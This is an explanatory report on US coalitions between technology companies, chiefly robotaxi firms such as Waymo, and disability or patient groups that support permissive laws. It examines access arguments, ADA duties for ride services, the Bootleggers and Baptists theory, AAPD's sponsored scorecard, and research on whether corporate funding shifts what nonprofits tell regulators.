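# Accessibility and public interest arguments in coalitions for permissive technology and AI law

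## What counts as a permissive technology law, and what are the access and public interest arguments for one?

Technology companies in the United States often campaign for lighter rules alongside disability, patient, consumer or child safety groups. They have done so on self-driving cars, telehealth (medical care by video or telephone) and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Companies want these allies because a nonprofit that speaks for patients or disabled people can vouch for a bill more credibly than a company that would profit from it. The allies argue that the law would widen access to a service or benefit the public. The strength of that argument depends on what the bill would change and what existing law already gives the people the allies speak for.

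A permissive law lets companies sell or use a technology with fewer prior approvals, duties or liabilities than they would face under the realistic alternative. The term is neutral. Some permissive laws are plainly sensible, and disability groups have asked for a few.

### Forms of permissive law

Lawmakers can loosen the rules by preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower ones from making their own rules on a subject. New York, Chicago and San Francisco require taxis and ride companies to provide accessible service. The Consortium for Constituents with Disabilities, a coalition of national disability organisations, warned senators in *Disability Advocacy Organizations Submit Letter Calling for Disability-Inclusive AV Policy* (2026) that broad preemption in a law on autonomous vehicles (AVs) could restrict local requirements like these.

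An exemption lets a product skip a standard that other products must meet. A workshop that fits a ramp to a minivan so that someone can ride in their own wheelchair relies on exemptions from federal crash standards.

A temporary waiver suspends a rule, usually in an emergency. The US government loosened its rules on remote care as a stopgap during the 2020 pandemic, and it has repeatedly extended these telehealth flexibilities.

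Liability caps leave a company's legal duties in place but limit what it pays for harm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of nuclear power plant operators.

A permissive technology law can also be a narrow rule that blocks a stricter one, which is the form outsiders most easily miss. California legislators passed the state's Consumer Privacy Act in 2018 so that the sponsors of a ballot measure would withdraw it. The measure would have let residents sue over any violation, whereas the act lets them sue only over data breaches. The act was still the toughest general privacy law in any state, but its limits on lawsuits made it more permissive than the measure voters might otherwise have approved.

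Whether a law counts as permissive depends on what would happen without it. Suppose a state passes a law that lets driverless cars onto public roads once the operator has a permit. If the old traffic code effectively banned any car without a human at the wheel, the new law is permissive. If the old code did not address driverless cars and they were already on the road, the same law adds a restriction. People who fight over a bill often agree about its text and disagree about what would happen without it. A company may predict fifty conflicting state laws, or say that it will not launch at all, while its critics expect a stronger bill next year. Nobody can check either forecast at the time of the vote.

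### The access argument

The access argument has a simple shape:

1. A group of people cannot now get a service.
2. A technology would let them get it.
3. A rule delays the technology or keeps it off the market.
4. So lawmakers should loosen the rule.

The conclusion also requires that no other route would give the group the service with less burden on everyone else, a premise speakers seldom state.

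The argument works for ramp conversions. Some wheelchair users cannot move to a car seat, and carmakers sell no passenger vehicle built for them. A converted minivan solves this problem, but crash standards would block the conversion without exemptions. The conversion may make the vehicle less safe in a crash, though that risk falls largely on the people who want the ramp, who according to the Consortium "regularly choose access over safety". The coalition wants Congress to keep the exemptions until manufacturers sell vehicles that need no conversion.

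Other uses of the argument fail because the technology does not fit the group. Disabled people have different needs. A blind passenger can ride in an ordinary self-driving sedan if the app and controls work by sound or touch, but a passenger who stays in a power wheelchair cannot get in. The National Disability Institute estimated in 2022 that autonomous vehicles could lead to 4.4 million more jobs for people with disabilities, a figure that the Consortium's letter repeats. But the estimate as the letter gives it concerns accessible and affordable vehicles, and advocates who quote it in support of self-driving cars in general leave out that condition.

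Sometimes access is limited by supply rather than regulation. The best evidence is *Lowell v. Lyft, Inc* (2026), a Second Circuit case about ordinary ride services. Harriet Lowell, who travels by motorised scooter, and a disability organisation in Westchester County, New York, wanted Lyft to offer vehicles there that people can enter and ride in while staying in their wheelchairs. No regulation stopped Lyft from doing so, but it lacked vehicles and drivers. In 2020 Lyft messaged more than 26,000 drivers around Philadelphia and Delaware to find people with accessible vehicles, and offered bonuses. Fewer than 130 replied, and one ended up driving. In New York City, Lyft paid a rental company to supply accessible vehicles to its drivers, who then spent 2 per cent of their time on wheelchair rides. Deregulation does little about a shortage like that. Self-driving technology would remove the need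 for a driver, but somebody would still have to build or convert the vehicle, and converters' prices had recently risen to about $25,000 per vehicle.

The argument is also weaker wherever a condition could secure access without loosening the law. Lyft divides the country into more than 300 regions and offers wheelchair-accessible rides in nine cities. The people who depend on these vehicles make up at most 1 per cent of the population, so a company would be unlikely to serve them unprompted. The trial court found that Lyft had launched the service only where a law required it or someone subsidised it, which suggests that a mandate or a subsidy can get a service started. Lyft has, however, kept the service going in Dallas, where the requirement has since lapsed.

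The design of an access condition affects how well it works, however. A 2018 California law charges ride companies a fee to pay for wheelchair access. According to KQED's *Lyft's Got to Look Into Its Soul*, Lyft's side said in court that the programme had made $1.8 million available to the company since 2019, but that a local service needed at least $2 million a year. Lyft therefore paid the fee and left the money largely unused, so on that account a company could meet the condition without carrying any wheelchair users.

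### The public interest argument

The public interest argument is broader and looser than the access argument. Supporters argue that the technology would bring some general good, such as fewer road deaths or safer products for children, and that this particular law would bring it sooner or make it more likely. They conclude that the law serves the community and not only the companies behind it.

The argument's strongest point is that delay can harm people. If a new device is safer than the one it replaces, each year of waiting harms people who can never be identified. Regulators get public blame for approving a dangerous product, but usually not for holding back a good one. Supporters of lighter rules are right that this makes officials more cautious.

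The second premise is usually the weak one, because the technology's benefit might arrive at nearly the same speed under a stricter law. In February 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on self-driving cars, and its announcement cited saving lives and mobility for people who cannot drive. Both are claims about the vehicles. According to the Consortium, the draft bill then circulating in the House of Representatives did not address access and safety for disabled passengers at all. A reader can test a public interest claim by checking whether the bill contains an enforceable duty to provide the benefit, meaning one that someone can be penalised or sued for breaking. Without such a duty, the benefit depends on the company's goodwill or on the market. That may be enough, but supporters then need to explain why.

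### How a bill moves, and where outside groups come in

A federal bill often starts as a discussion draft, which a committee or a member circulates for comment. NAEYC's *The Federal Legislative Process, or How a Bill Becomes a Law* describes the usual steps after that. A member of the House or the Senate introduces the bill, and the chamber refers it to a committee. The committee may hold hearings, where witnesses testify, and then a markup, where members amend the text and vote on it. After the committee reports the bill, the full chamber debates it and votes. The other chamber then takes up the bill, the two settle their differences, and the president signs or vetoes the result.

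A bill's path through Congress is rarely predictable, and many bills do not follow the standard stages, according to *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. Party leaders can also fold a bill into a larger package, so a group that saves its effort for the markup may find that the bill never gets one.

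Outside groups enter the written record mainly at the hearing, as witnesses or by letter. The Consortium's letter is a typical sign-on letter, a joint text that organisations endorse by adding their names. Nineteen organisations signed it and addressed it to the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, on the day of the hearing. They also attached their own bill language, which many such letters omit. An ask, meaning a specific provision that a group wants in the bill, is much easier to track when it comes as draft text, because anyone can later compare it with the text that passed, which isn't possible with a general statement of support.

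Committees accept letters freely, but entering a letter in the record doesn't oblige anyone to change the bill. Only members can offer amendments at the markup, so an outside group needs a member willing to propose its wording. Much of the bargaining takes place in private meetings before the markup, and little of it appears in the public record.

### What the Americans with Disabilities Act requires of taxis and ride companies

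Access arguments about transport start from the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), the main federal law against disability discrimination. Title III covers private companies whose main business is transporting people. Uber and Lyft have argued that they are software firms that only connect drivers with riders. Courts have mostly rejected this argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Applying the Americans with Disabilities Act to Ridesharing Companies* (2026). In one representative ruling, the judge pointed to Uber's control over where the service runs, what rides cost and who may drive.

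Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Transportation Services for Individuals with Disabilities (ADA)* (2024), a taxi company may not refuse a passenger who can use its cars or charge disabled passengers more than others, and its drivers must help to stow wheelchairs. The Transportation Department's official commentary, an appendix in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), explains that a company that charges a dollar to put luggage in the boot may charge a dollar for a folding wheelchair, but not two. The company may not make a wheelchair user who can use an ordinary car wait for a van with a lift, and pressure from an insurer does not justify turning anyone away. Companies must also carry service animals and make reasonable modifications to their policies unless a change would fundamentally alter the service.

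The ADA exempts automobiles from its duty to buy accessible vehicles, and its regulation does not require a taxi company to buy other kinds of vehicle in order to have some accessible ones. According to ILRU's *Private entities providing taxi service*, a federal appeals court accepted in *Toomer v. City Cab* (2006) that a fleet with no accessible vehicles can comply with the law.

A company that buys a new van must buy an accessible one, unless its system as a whole gives disabled people equivalent service. The regulation measures equivalence by response time, fares, area served, hours, information, reservations, capacity limits and restrictions on the purpose of a trip. On the face of the regulation, a company that buys its own fleet for a robotaxi service, whose cars have no human driver on board, must meet this requirement for small vans but has no duty to make sedans wheelchair-accessible.

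Wheelchair users have tried to close the gap through the duty to make reasonable modifications. The Congressional Research Service counted three such cases against ride companies that reached trial, and the companies won all three. The Second Circuit upheld the result in one of them, Lowell's, in August 2026. The judges held that plaintiffs must first persuade the court that their proposed change would work, and only then must the company prove that the change is unreasonable. Lowell's side wanted Lyft to display its wheelchair option in Westchester and ask drivers whether they had suitable vehicles, among other things. The trial judge found that an icon in an app would not create any service. Courts have also held that a company need not try out ideas to see which of them succeed, which makes the standard hard to meet for new technology when nobody has yet built a version that works.

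Enforcement is weaker than the list of duties suggests. The Transportation Department cannot police private operators under Title III and passes complaints to the Justice Department. Individuals can sue, but according to a legal digest from the National Academies Press, they can win only a court order, which helps explain why there have been relatively few cases. Blind passengers secured a national settlement with Uber in 2016. When the monitoring period ended in 2020, the judge declined to extend it but observed that discriminatory incidents had fallen "only slightly".

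The government can sue for money, and on 9 November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) sued Lyft for $53 million on behalf of disabled riders, plus a civil penalty. It alleges that drivers routinely turn away people with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, and that Lyft charges cancellation fees to riders it has unlawfully refused. A similar suit against Uber, filed in September 2025, survived a motion to dismiss in March 2026. These are still allegations, but they concern the act's clearest duties, 36 years after Congress passed it.

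States and cities may go further than the ADA. The Transportation Department states explicitly in its commentary that a state can enforce a law requiring a higher degree of service, and local mandates for wheelchair-accessible rides depend on that freedom. A federal law that preempted these mandates could end the duty to offer such rides even if the ADA stayed the same.

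## How do companies and nonprofit groups form an alliance, and what does each side get?

A robotaxi company needs lawmakers to let it operate, and many disabled people need reliable rides. Alliances grow out of shared interests like this. In an alliance, companies or their trade bodies work with nonprofit groups to support or oppose a bill, whether or not money changes hands. Disability groups and self-driving car companies have publicised much of their work together, so it is fairly easy to trace how their alliances form.

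### From first contact to a lawmaker's office

A company starts by looking for people whose needs its product could meet. Blind people were a natural choice for self-driving cars, because they cannot drive but can ride in an ordinary car. Waymo approached them early, when it was still Google's self-driving car project, according to *Robotaxis could be revolutionary for blind people* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). Its first outside passenger was Steve Mahan, the former head of the Santa Clara Valley Blind Center, who rode with a safety driver in 2012. In 2015 he became the first person to ride in one of its cars on public roads without one.

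After that, contact becomes regular. Companies ask groups to test products, invite them onto advisory networks and sponsor their events. Trade bodies hold workshops. The carmakers' trade body ran a series of three on self-driving vehicles and accessibility, according to *We Will Ride*, a web page on the self-driving car work of the American Association of People with Disabilities (AAPD). The workshops covered law and policy as well as the needs of disabled and older passengers.

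Sponsoring a nonprofit's event can give a company informal contact with legislators. The programme for AAPD's thirtieth-anniversary gala in Washington included an advertisement from Waymo, alongside others from JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Starbucks (AAPD, 2025). The speakers included Senator Tammy Duckworth, who sits on the Commerce Committee, which held the February 2026 hearing on self-driving cars. Most of the advertisers had no stake in that subject, and Duckworth, who lost her legs in the Iraq War, has her own record on accessible transport. Even if nobody discusses a bill, such an event can help a company by putting its staff and a legislator in the same room as guests of a group they both respect.

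The two sides then settle on language they can both use. They seldom publish drafts, but readers can compare their public statements. The National Council on Independent Living (NCIL), an organisation run by and for disabled people, welcomed Waymo's expansion to Washington, D.C. in a press release. Waymo had earlier written that the members of its advisory network "share in the mission of improving access, mobility and safety". NCIL used the same words with one extra comma, and ended its release with a paragraph about Waymo's mission. Press officers often reuse a partner's stock text, and NCIL added its own condition that disabled people must be partners from the start, but it did not mention wheelchair-accessible vehicles.

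Finally, the groups take the message to lawmakers by signing letters, testifying and holding meetings. At a D.C. Council hearing in July 2026 on a bill to allow robotaxis from 2028, Claire Stanley of the American Council of the Blind spoke in favour, giving a personal account that a company lobbyist could not. She said she "experienced freedom" on her first driverless ride, in Phoenix.

Groups like AAPD can also mobilize many advocates. In about a month in 2025, AAPD sent more than 120 disabled advocates from 33 states to 126 meetings on Capitol Hill. The meetings were about pay, special education and benefits, not cars, but they show how much a company stands to gain if such a group takes up its bill.

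### What each side gets

The company gets a witness that has no product to sell, as well as help it would otherwise have to buy. For example, NCIL planned to run focus groups and usability tests with Waymo through Centers for Independent Living, which are local service organisations run by disabled people, and to distribute material about the launch through its national network.

The nonprofit group gets to talk to engineers while they can still change the design. It may also get funding or a clause in the bill. The clause is usually worth the most. Influence over design lasts only as long as the company wants it to, but the clause survives a change of management and binds every company, including those that never spoke to the group.

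The two sides also benefit at different times. The company gets what it wanted when the bill passes, but a group that relied on a promise must still wait for the company to keep it, and by then the group has lost most of its leverage. A group can avoid this problem by getting an enforceable duty written into the bill.

Some disability groups have therefore chosen other partners. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), a law and policy organisation, worked with safety, consumer and civil rights advocates on the AV Tenets, a framework for Congress on autonomous vehicles. DREDF (2025) told a panel convened by the National Council on Disability, a federal agency, that "we do not believe accessibility will be provided unless it is required," and urged other disability advocates to help hold the industry accountable. Others welcome the technology but also want accessibility to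 be required. In Disability Rights Oregon's *Statement on Waymo Driverless Cars in Portland* (2026), deputy legal director Tom Stenson called the city's announcement exciting but said accessible options must be "a guarantee, not just a PR talking point".

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known theory of such alliances comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. The theory grew out of his work on a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. When he joined in 1976, he expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid the reviewers would get rid of the rules.

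Yandle concluded that companies often want regulation because a carefully drafted rule protects them from competitors while the public believes it serves everyone. His example was laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, also support them because the laws close their legal competitors for a day. Both sides gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

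Yandle's Sunday law is an illustration rather than a documented case, because he named no state or vote. He gave better evidence in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), which describes how the 1977 Clean Air Act required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule, as did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, who would otherwise have lost business to cleaner western coal. In the early 1990s, limits on logging to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest and drove up lumber prices. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with its own land, earned 81 per cent more in one quarter than a year before.

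The 1999 article also argued that bootleggers care about the details of a rule, while Baptists may care mostly about the principle. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, for example, but not a ban on drinking it. The same applies to alliances for permissive laws. A company can praise accessibility in a bill's statement of purpose and still oppose a section that would require accessible vehicles. A group that checks only whether the bill honours its principle can miss the difference between the stated purpose and what the bill requires.

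Other parts of the theory fit these alliances badly. Yandle sought to explain why costly regulation arises and lasts, whereas the companies here want fewer rules. Susan Dudley, a former federal regulatory official, tried to extend the theory to a deregulatory period in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018). She found that the pattern persists, but that which moral arguments win depends greatly on the administration in power.

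The motives also differ, because many disability groups want the companies' product, whereas the Baptists did not want the bootleggers' liquor. Stanley has a guide dog, and ride-hailing drivers have refused to carry it more times than she can count. She would be a customer of the companies whose bill she supported. That makes her endorsement more informative than a Baptist's, since she has tried the product and has a reason to care whether it works. It may also weaken her side's bargaining position, because a group whose members want the car this year will find it hard to threaten to oppose the bill.

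Yandle's two parties do not need to meet, either. His bootleggers stay out of sight and spend some of their expected profits on politicians. In a modern alliance the company may pay the group directly, and it often advertises the relationship. Yandle anticipated some of this. He wrote of companies in the debate over the 1997 Kyoto climate agreement that bootleggers had begun to appear "in Baptist costumes". When Waymo launched its advisory network, it adopted the disability movement's slogan, "nothing about us without us". The reading list for Yandle's 1999 article includes a 1990 paper by J. F. Shogren on how bootleggers might best subsidise Baptists. Researchers have tried to measure whether such payments change what groups tell government.

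### The main forms of alliance

The loosest form of alliance is an advisory network, which a company sets up and asks for feedback. A group can join without committing to a position on any bill, though the company can still cite the list of members.

In a sponsored programme, the nonprofit runs the work and companies pay for some of it. The nonprofit chooses the partners and publishes under its own name, so a sponsor has less control than the owner of a network does. The sponsor can still decline to renew its funding.

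A standing coalition has its own staff and name and outlasts any single bill. PAVE, short for Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, brings together companies and nonprofit groups. In its annual report for 2025, PAVE (2026) described an event that reached hundreds of policymakers in Louisiana. PAVE also ran a workshop in Washington for congressional staff with the carmakers' trade body, the law firm K&L Gates and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. Explaining a technology is different from asking for a vote, but staff who learn about self-driving cars from these hosts may adopt their view of the problem before they see a bill. Telehealth companies and patient groups have also formed standing coalitions, and United for Autonomy has taken part in the debate over the federal self-driving bills.

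A campaign committee exists to win one contest, often a ballot measure, and usually must report its donors and spending to election authorities. OpenAI funded one in California whose message was child safety.

A front group presents itself as independent although an undisclosed interest created, funds or directs it. A nonprofit can take most of its money from one industry without being a front group, provided that it discloses the funding and makes its own decisions. Critics sometimes use the label too broadly, for any nonprofit that takes corporate money. AAPD does not fit the definition, since disability leaders founded it in 1995, long before anyone sold robotaxi rides, and it names its sponsors on its website.

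The forms overlap in practice. Within one year, a national disability group can test a company's product, sign a coalition letter and accept sponsorship for a dinner.

### We Will Ride and its scorecard

AAPD runs We Will Ride, a programme that brings together disability organisations that deal with self-driving car companies. The name comes from the rallying cry of the Gang of 19, disabled protesters who demanded accessible buses in Colorado in 1978. The ten participants include three national organisations of or for blind people, as well as Paralyzed Veterans of America and United Spinal Association, many of whose members use wheelchairs. DREDF, which publicly doubts that companies will provide access voluntarily, also takes part.

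AAPD says that Uber, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, support its work on accessible self-driving vehicles, which does not mean that the other nine groups receive any of the money. An earlier version of the page, AAPD's *We Will Ride*, listed Cruise and Waymo as sponsors. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, and anything disability groups had persuaded Cruise to build ended with it. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, the National Association of the Deaf and The Arc, which represents people with intellectual disabilities, are no longer listed as members. The American Foundation for the Blind, Easterseals and the National Disability Institute have joined. AAPD gives no reason for the changes.

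The programme's main tool is a scorecard, which rates the industry that pays for it. AAPD surveys companies about their progress towards a vehicle that people with many kinds of disability can use, including people in power wheelchairs. AAPD (2020) published the first results, based on 29 criteria, and reported that no manufacturer sold a vehicle that was fully accessible without expensive modification by another firm. The third edition used 31 criteria. In announcing it, AAPD (2022) highlighted "significant internal accessibility progress" at carmakers but repeated that no manufacturer offered a fully accessible vehicle.

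The scorecard's main weakness is that a company can improve its score by consulting disabled people, testing with them and setting up an internal accessibility team, yet still sell nothing that a power wheelchair user can enter. As a survey, it also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Companies can easily publicise the favourable results. In its 2020 post *AAPD scorecard vehicle accessibility is improving but much work remains*, Waymo reported that carmakers were talking more with disability groups and involving them in design, though the headline did include the caveat.

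For 2025-2026, AAPD extended the scorecard to companies that operate self-driving cars and to ride-hailing companies, the categories that cover its three sponsors, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. AAPD examined accessible design, testing with disabled people and public accountability. Its summary reports progress and persistent barriers, and says that self-driving cars will deliver on their promise only if companies build in accessibility from the start. The summary does not name any company, including the sponsors.

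The National Council on Disability (2026), an outside body with no sponsorship at stake, was blunter. In June 2026 it told the Transportation Department that the businesses then providing fully autonomous robotaxi rides used small vehicles and offered no wheelchair-accessible autonomous option. Readers can check the scorecard against this finding, so a good wheelchair-access rating for a robotaxi operator in that period would be hard to justify.

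AAPD's support for a city bill is better evidence of its independence. In December 2026 AAPD (2026) and DREDF welcomed the D.C. Council's first vote for the For-Hire Passenger Service Reform Act, which would apply to taxis and to ride-hailing services such as Uber. Companies would have to offer accessible rides through the same apps that other passengers use. They could face fines for excessive delays and a penalty for each accessible trip that a passenger requested but did not get. A 25-cent surcharge on trips in vehicles that are not wheelchair-accessible would help pay for vehicles that are. AAPD called the measures an unprecedented step forward, suggested the bill as a model for other places and urged the council to keep the measures in the final vote, which it expected on 15 December.

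Uber's sponsorship did not stop AAPD from supporting enforceable duties on Uber. But this single case concerns ordinary ride-hailing, while Uber's money supports work on self-driving cars, so it does not show how hard AAPD would press Waymo or Zoox for a similar penalty in a robotaxi bill.

### The Waymo Accessibility Network

Waymo's network began with 13 organisations. Eight were national groups, such as the National Federation of the Blind and the Epilepsy Foundation. Three worked in San Francisco and two in Arizona, where Waymo already operated. The network now lists 20, including the original 13. Five of them, among them AAPD, the American Council of the Blind and United Spinal Association, are also in We Will Ride. The local members are still all from the San Francisco area or Arizona, although Waymo has since expanded well beyond those areas.

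Waymo said it would work with members on user research and product testing. The leaders it quoted at the launch spoke more about the relationship than about results. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, said his organisation had shared its expertise on accessible self-driving technology with its partners for more than ten years. Vincenzo Piscopo of United Spinal Association called the network an example for Waymo's competitors, but neither leader named a feature that his members had changed.

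NCIL came closer to doing so, although it is not on Waymo's list of members. It credited the experience of disabled riders for several parts of the service:

- support for screen readers in the app, with labelled buttons and spoken feedback
- a honk or a tune from the car to help riders find it
- audio in the car that announces the start of the ride and other key events
- directions by sight, sound or vibration for the walk to and from the car
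- a setting that shortens that walk

These changes are useful, and a blind passenger could not easily use a driverless car without some of them. It is harder to say how much the network contributed. Waymo already offered audio cues and screen reader support when it launched the network, which it described as a way to formalise an older collaboration. Companies rarely publish what they would have built without advice, so outsiders have to rely on accounts from the two sides, and both benefit from saying the collaboration works.

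Every feature on NCIL's list helps people who can already get into the car, and none lets a passenger ride in a wheelchair. The reason may be cost more than indifference, since a new sound needs only software, while a ramp needs a different vehicle. Advice within a network tends to work best for changes a company can make cheaply, so groups have more reason to seek a mandate or subsidy for expensive ones.

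### Which public records reveal an alliance

No single register lists alliances, so readers have to put several records together.

Committee records are a good place to start looking for alliances between companies and nonprofits. Legislative staff in California publish lists of the organisations for and against a bill, and the news organisation CalMatters compiles positions from testimony and letters to committees. According to CalMatters' *Waymo*, the company opposed AB 33, a 2025 bill on autonomous vehicles, and its lobbyist Michael Magee testified at a Transportation Committee hearing that April. A researcher could then check which nonprofits also opposed the bill. However, CalMatters' data skips 2019 to 2022, and a shared position does not prove coordination, since blind riders could support a robotaxi bill without ever having spoken to Waymo.

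Federal lobbying filings show whom a lobbyist worked for, which issues or bills the work covered and roughly how much it cost, but not necessarily which side the client took. When the client is a coalition, the lobbyist may also have to name an outside organisation that pays more than $5,000 in a quarter and helps direct the lobbying.

Sponsor pages and event programmes show links between organisations that lobbying records list separately. They usually omit the amounts given, and organisations overwrite them. AAPD's current page doesn't show that Cruise was a sponsor, for example, so archived copies are worth checking. Press releases also help, especially when two organisations describe a programme in the same words.

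ProPublica's *American Association Of People With Disabilities*, which uses tax return data, puts AAPD's 2024 revenue at $4.85 million, 94.3 per cent of it from contributions. AAPD spent about $579,000 more than it took in that year and had a similar deficit in 2023, though it still held $8.8 million in net assets. Readers cannot tell from these figures what Uber, Waymo or Zoox paid, because the contributions total combines companies, foundations and individuals, and a charity can leave donors' names out of the public copy of its return.

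The money is sometimes easier to trace from the payer's side, because company foundations have to list their grants and trade associations have to list their larger ones. Payments made directly from a company's marketing or policy budget don't appear on either list, and the public may learn of them only if the nonprofit names the sponsor, as AAPD does.

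## Does company money change what nonprofit groups tell government?

A nonprofit's endorsement of a bill is more credible than a company's only if the nonprofit would have refused to endorse a bad bill. Company funding can make that refusal less likely.

### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose a lawmaker thinks a bill has a 50 per cent chance of being good for the public. She knows that a disability group endorses 80 per cent of good bills and 20 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100 bills like this one, the group endorses 40 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones. So 40 of the 50 bills it endorses are good, and its endorsement should raise her estimate from 50 to 80 per cent.

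Now a company starts to fund the group, and the group becomes more willing to endorse bills. Of the same 100 bills, it endorses 45 of the 50 good ones (90 per cent) and 30 of the 50 bad ones (60 per cent). Only 45 of the 75 endorsed bills are good, so an endorsed bill now has a 60 per cent chance of being good. A lawmaker who doesn't know about the money will still think the chance is 80 per cent.

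Before the funding, the group declined to endorse 10 good bills and 40 bad ones, and afterwards 5 good bills and 20 bad ones. In both cases, 20 per cent of the bills it turned down were good, so with these numbers a lawmaker can take a sponsored group's refusal as seriously as an independent group's. For the same reason, AAPD's support for penalties on Uber, one of the sponsors of We Will Ride, carries more weight.

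A company can also mislead a lawmaker without changing any group's opinion. Suppose five groups judge the bill honestly and independently, with the original rates of 80 per cent for liking a good bill and 20 per cent for liking a bad one, but none can afford to write to Congress. The company finds one that likes the bill and pays for its letter. If the bill is good, at least one of the five will almost certainly like it, but if the bill is bad, there is still a 67 per cent chance that one will. A lawmaker who knows how the letter came about should therefore put the chance that the bill is good at about 60 per cent, even though the group believes every word it wrote. A lawmaker who thinks the group came forward unprompted will again put it at 80 per cent.

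These rates are invented. Researchers have tried to find out how much real groups' positions shift with company money, and how often officials know about the funding.

### Grants and comments on federal rules

*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studies the comments that organisations send to federal agencies. An agency that proposes a rule must usually publish it, invite comments and consider them, so the comments are a dated record of what companies and nonprofits told government. The paper matches comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by the foundations of the largest American companies. The sample covers 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits that had received such a grant and had commented at least once.

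The economists first tested whether a company and a nonprofit were more likely to comment on the same rule in the same year around the time of a grant. Across all possible pairs, this happened 0.175 per cent of the time. The rate was 76 per cent higher when the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money in that year or the year before. This estimate compares each pair with itself in other years, so a lasting affinity, such as the one between a drug company and a health charity, cannot account for it. When the economists also allowed for years in which either side was unusually active, the increase was 46 per cent. Grants in the year after a comment showed no such link, so companies do not seem to have been rewarding groups for past comments.

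The economists used software to measure how similar the comments' vocabulary was. After a recent grant, a nonprofit's comment was closer to its donor's by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, a small difference. When they compared each pair with itself over time, the figure was 6 per cent, but statistically significant only at the loose 10 per cent level. Two organisations can use the same words to argue opposite sides, so the economists also checked whether a grant was associated with a similar tone, and found no relationship. They concluded that grantees were not using their donors' vocabulary to argue against them, though the test did not show closer agreement either.

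Bertrand and colleagues illustrate the pattern with Bank of America, whose foundation gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes lending to low-income families and minorities. The next year both commented on a rule that would make lenders keep a 5 per cent stake in the mortgages they issued, except those that regulators deemed safe. Both made an access argument, warning that strict down payment requirements for the exemption would shut out borrowers. The economists do not allege deception, and Greenlining had good reason to worry about down payments even without a grant. But a regulator who read the two comments as independent would have overlooked the financial tie between them.

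The economists also examined how agencies responded. When an agency issues a final rule, it publishes a discussion of the comments. If a group that a company had recently funded also commented, this discussion was closer to the company's comment than to other companies' comments on the same rule, by 16 per cent of a standard deviation. Agencies that usually name commenters cited the company about a third more often. Adjusting for the company's spending on lobbying the agency did not change these results. Across all agencies, including those that rarely name anyone, the effect on citations was much smaller and in some tests not significant. The economists measured the discussion and not the rule itself, so they showed that the company got more attention, but not that it got the rule it wanted.

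The study also covers only rules, not bills, and only large companies that have foundations. It leaves out companies' direct gifts, which may make up much of the sponsorship in technology alliances, and its data end in 2016, before most of those alliances existed. None of the studies below measures technology companies' funding of disability or consumer groups, so applying the findings to robotaxis or AI bills involves some guesswork.

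### Grants that please legislators

A grant can help a company even if the recipient never writes to government, because legislators like to take credit for charities in their districts. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, tracked members of the House of Representatives as they joined or left committees that handled issues a company lobbied on. As a member became more relevant to the company, the company's foundation gave more to charities in the member's district. The company's political action committee, through which its employees give to candidates, also gave more to the member.

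The economists used the two responses to estimate how much corporate charity is political. A 1 per cent rise in the number of relevant issues was associated with a 0.64 per cent rise in campaign contributions and a 0.04 per cent rise in charitable giving. They assumed that campaign contributions are entirely political, then divided the second figure by the first to estimate that 6.3 per cent of the charity is political. For 2014 that would be about $1.13 billion, two and a half times what these committees gave to candidates in the 2013-14 election cycle.

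The estimate of the political share depends on a strong assumption, that a committee seat raises the value of charitable and campaign giving in the same proportion. If the seat mattered twice as much for campaign contributions, the share would double to 12.6 per cent. The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger. Foundations gave less to a district when its representative left Congress and a newcomer with less influence took over. A charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to get a corporate grant, even after controlling for its size, state and field.

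By this estimate, about 94 per cent of corporate giving still has no political motive of this kind. The link was strongest for education and social service charities, and weak and not statistically significant for health and environmental ones. This is evidence about where companies send money, not about whether recipients then change what they say.

### Patient groups and drug companies

Health researchers have studied nonprofits' funding the longest, because drug companies have given to patient groups for decades. Cleveland Clinic (2017) researchers surveyed leaders of American patient groups and found that 67 per cent of the groups took money from companies. According to MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding*, 289 of the 439 leaders approached replied, and 12 per cent of the funded groups got more than half their income from industry. Only 8 per cent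 of leaders said they felt pressure to fit their group's interests to those of corporate donors. That is somewhat reassuring, but people aren't always good judges of what influences them.

Large groups have closer ties to industry. Penn Medicine researchers studied 104 of them and found that 37 had a drug, biotech or device company executive on the board, while 12 had published policies on such conflicts of interest. Studies like these describe how common the money is, but The Transmitter pointed out that neither of the two surveys examined whether the groups lobbied Congress, wrote to lawmakers or took positions on bills.

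Few studies have examined whether industry-funded groups say different things from unfunded ones. *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies from several countries and found four that related funding to what groups said. On a European proposal about the information that drug companies may give the public, all six industry-funded groups supported a larger role for industry, and none of the five unfunded groups did. On two related questions, the funded and unfunded groups hardly differed. Among 16 groups with websites about breast cancer screening, the unfunded ones mentioned an average of 10 out of 17 possible harms and problems, while the funded ones mentioned 3.7, but with so few groups the difference could be due to chance. Groups funded by opioid makers were less likely than others to support federal prescribing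 guidelines.

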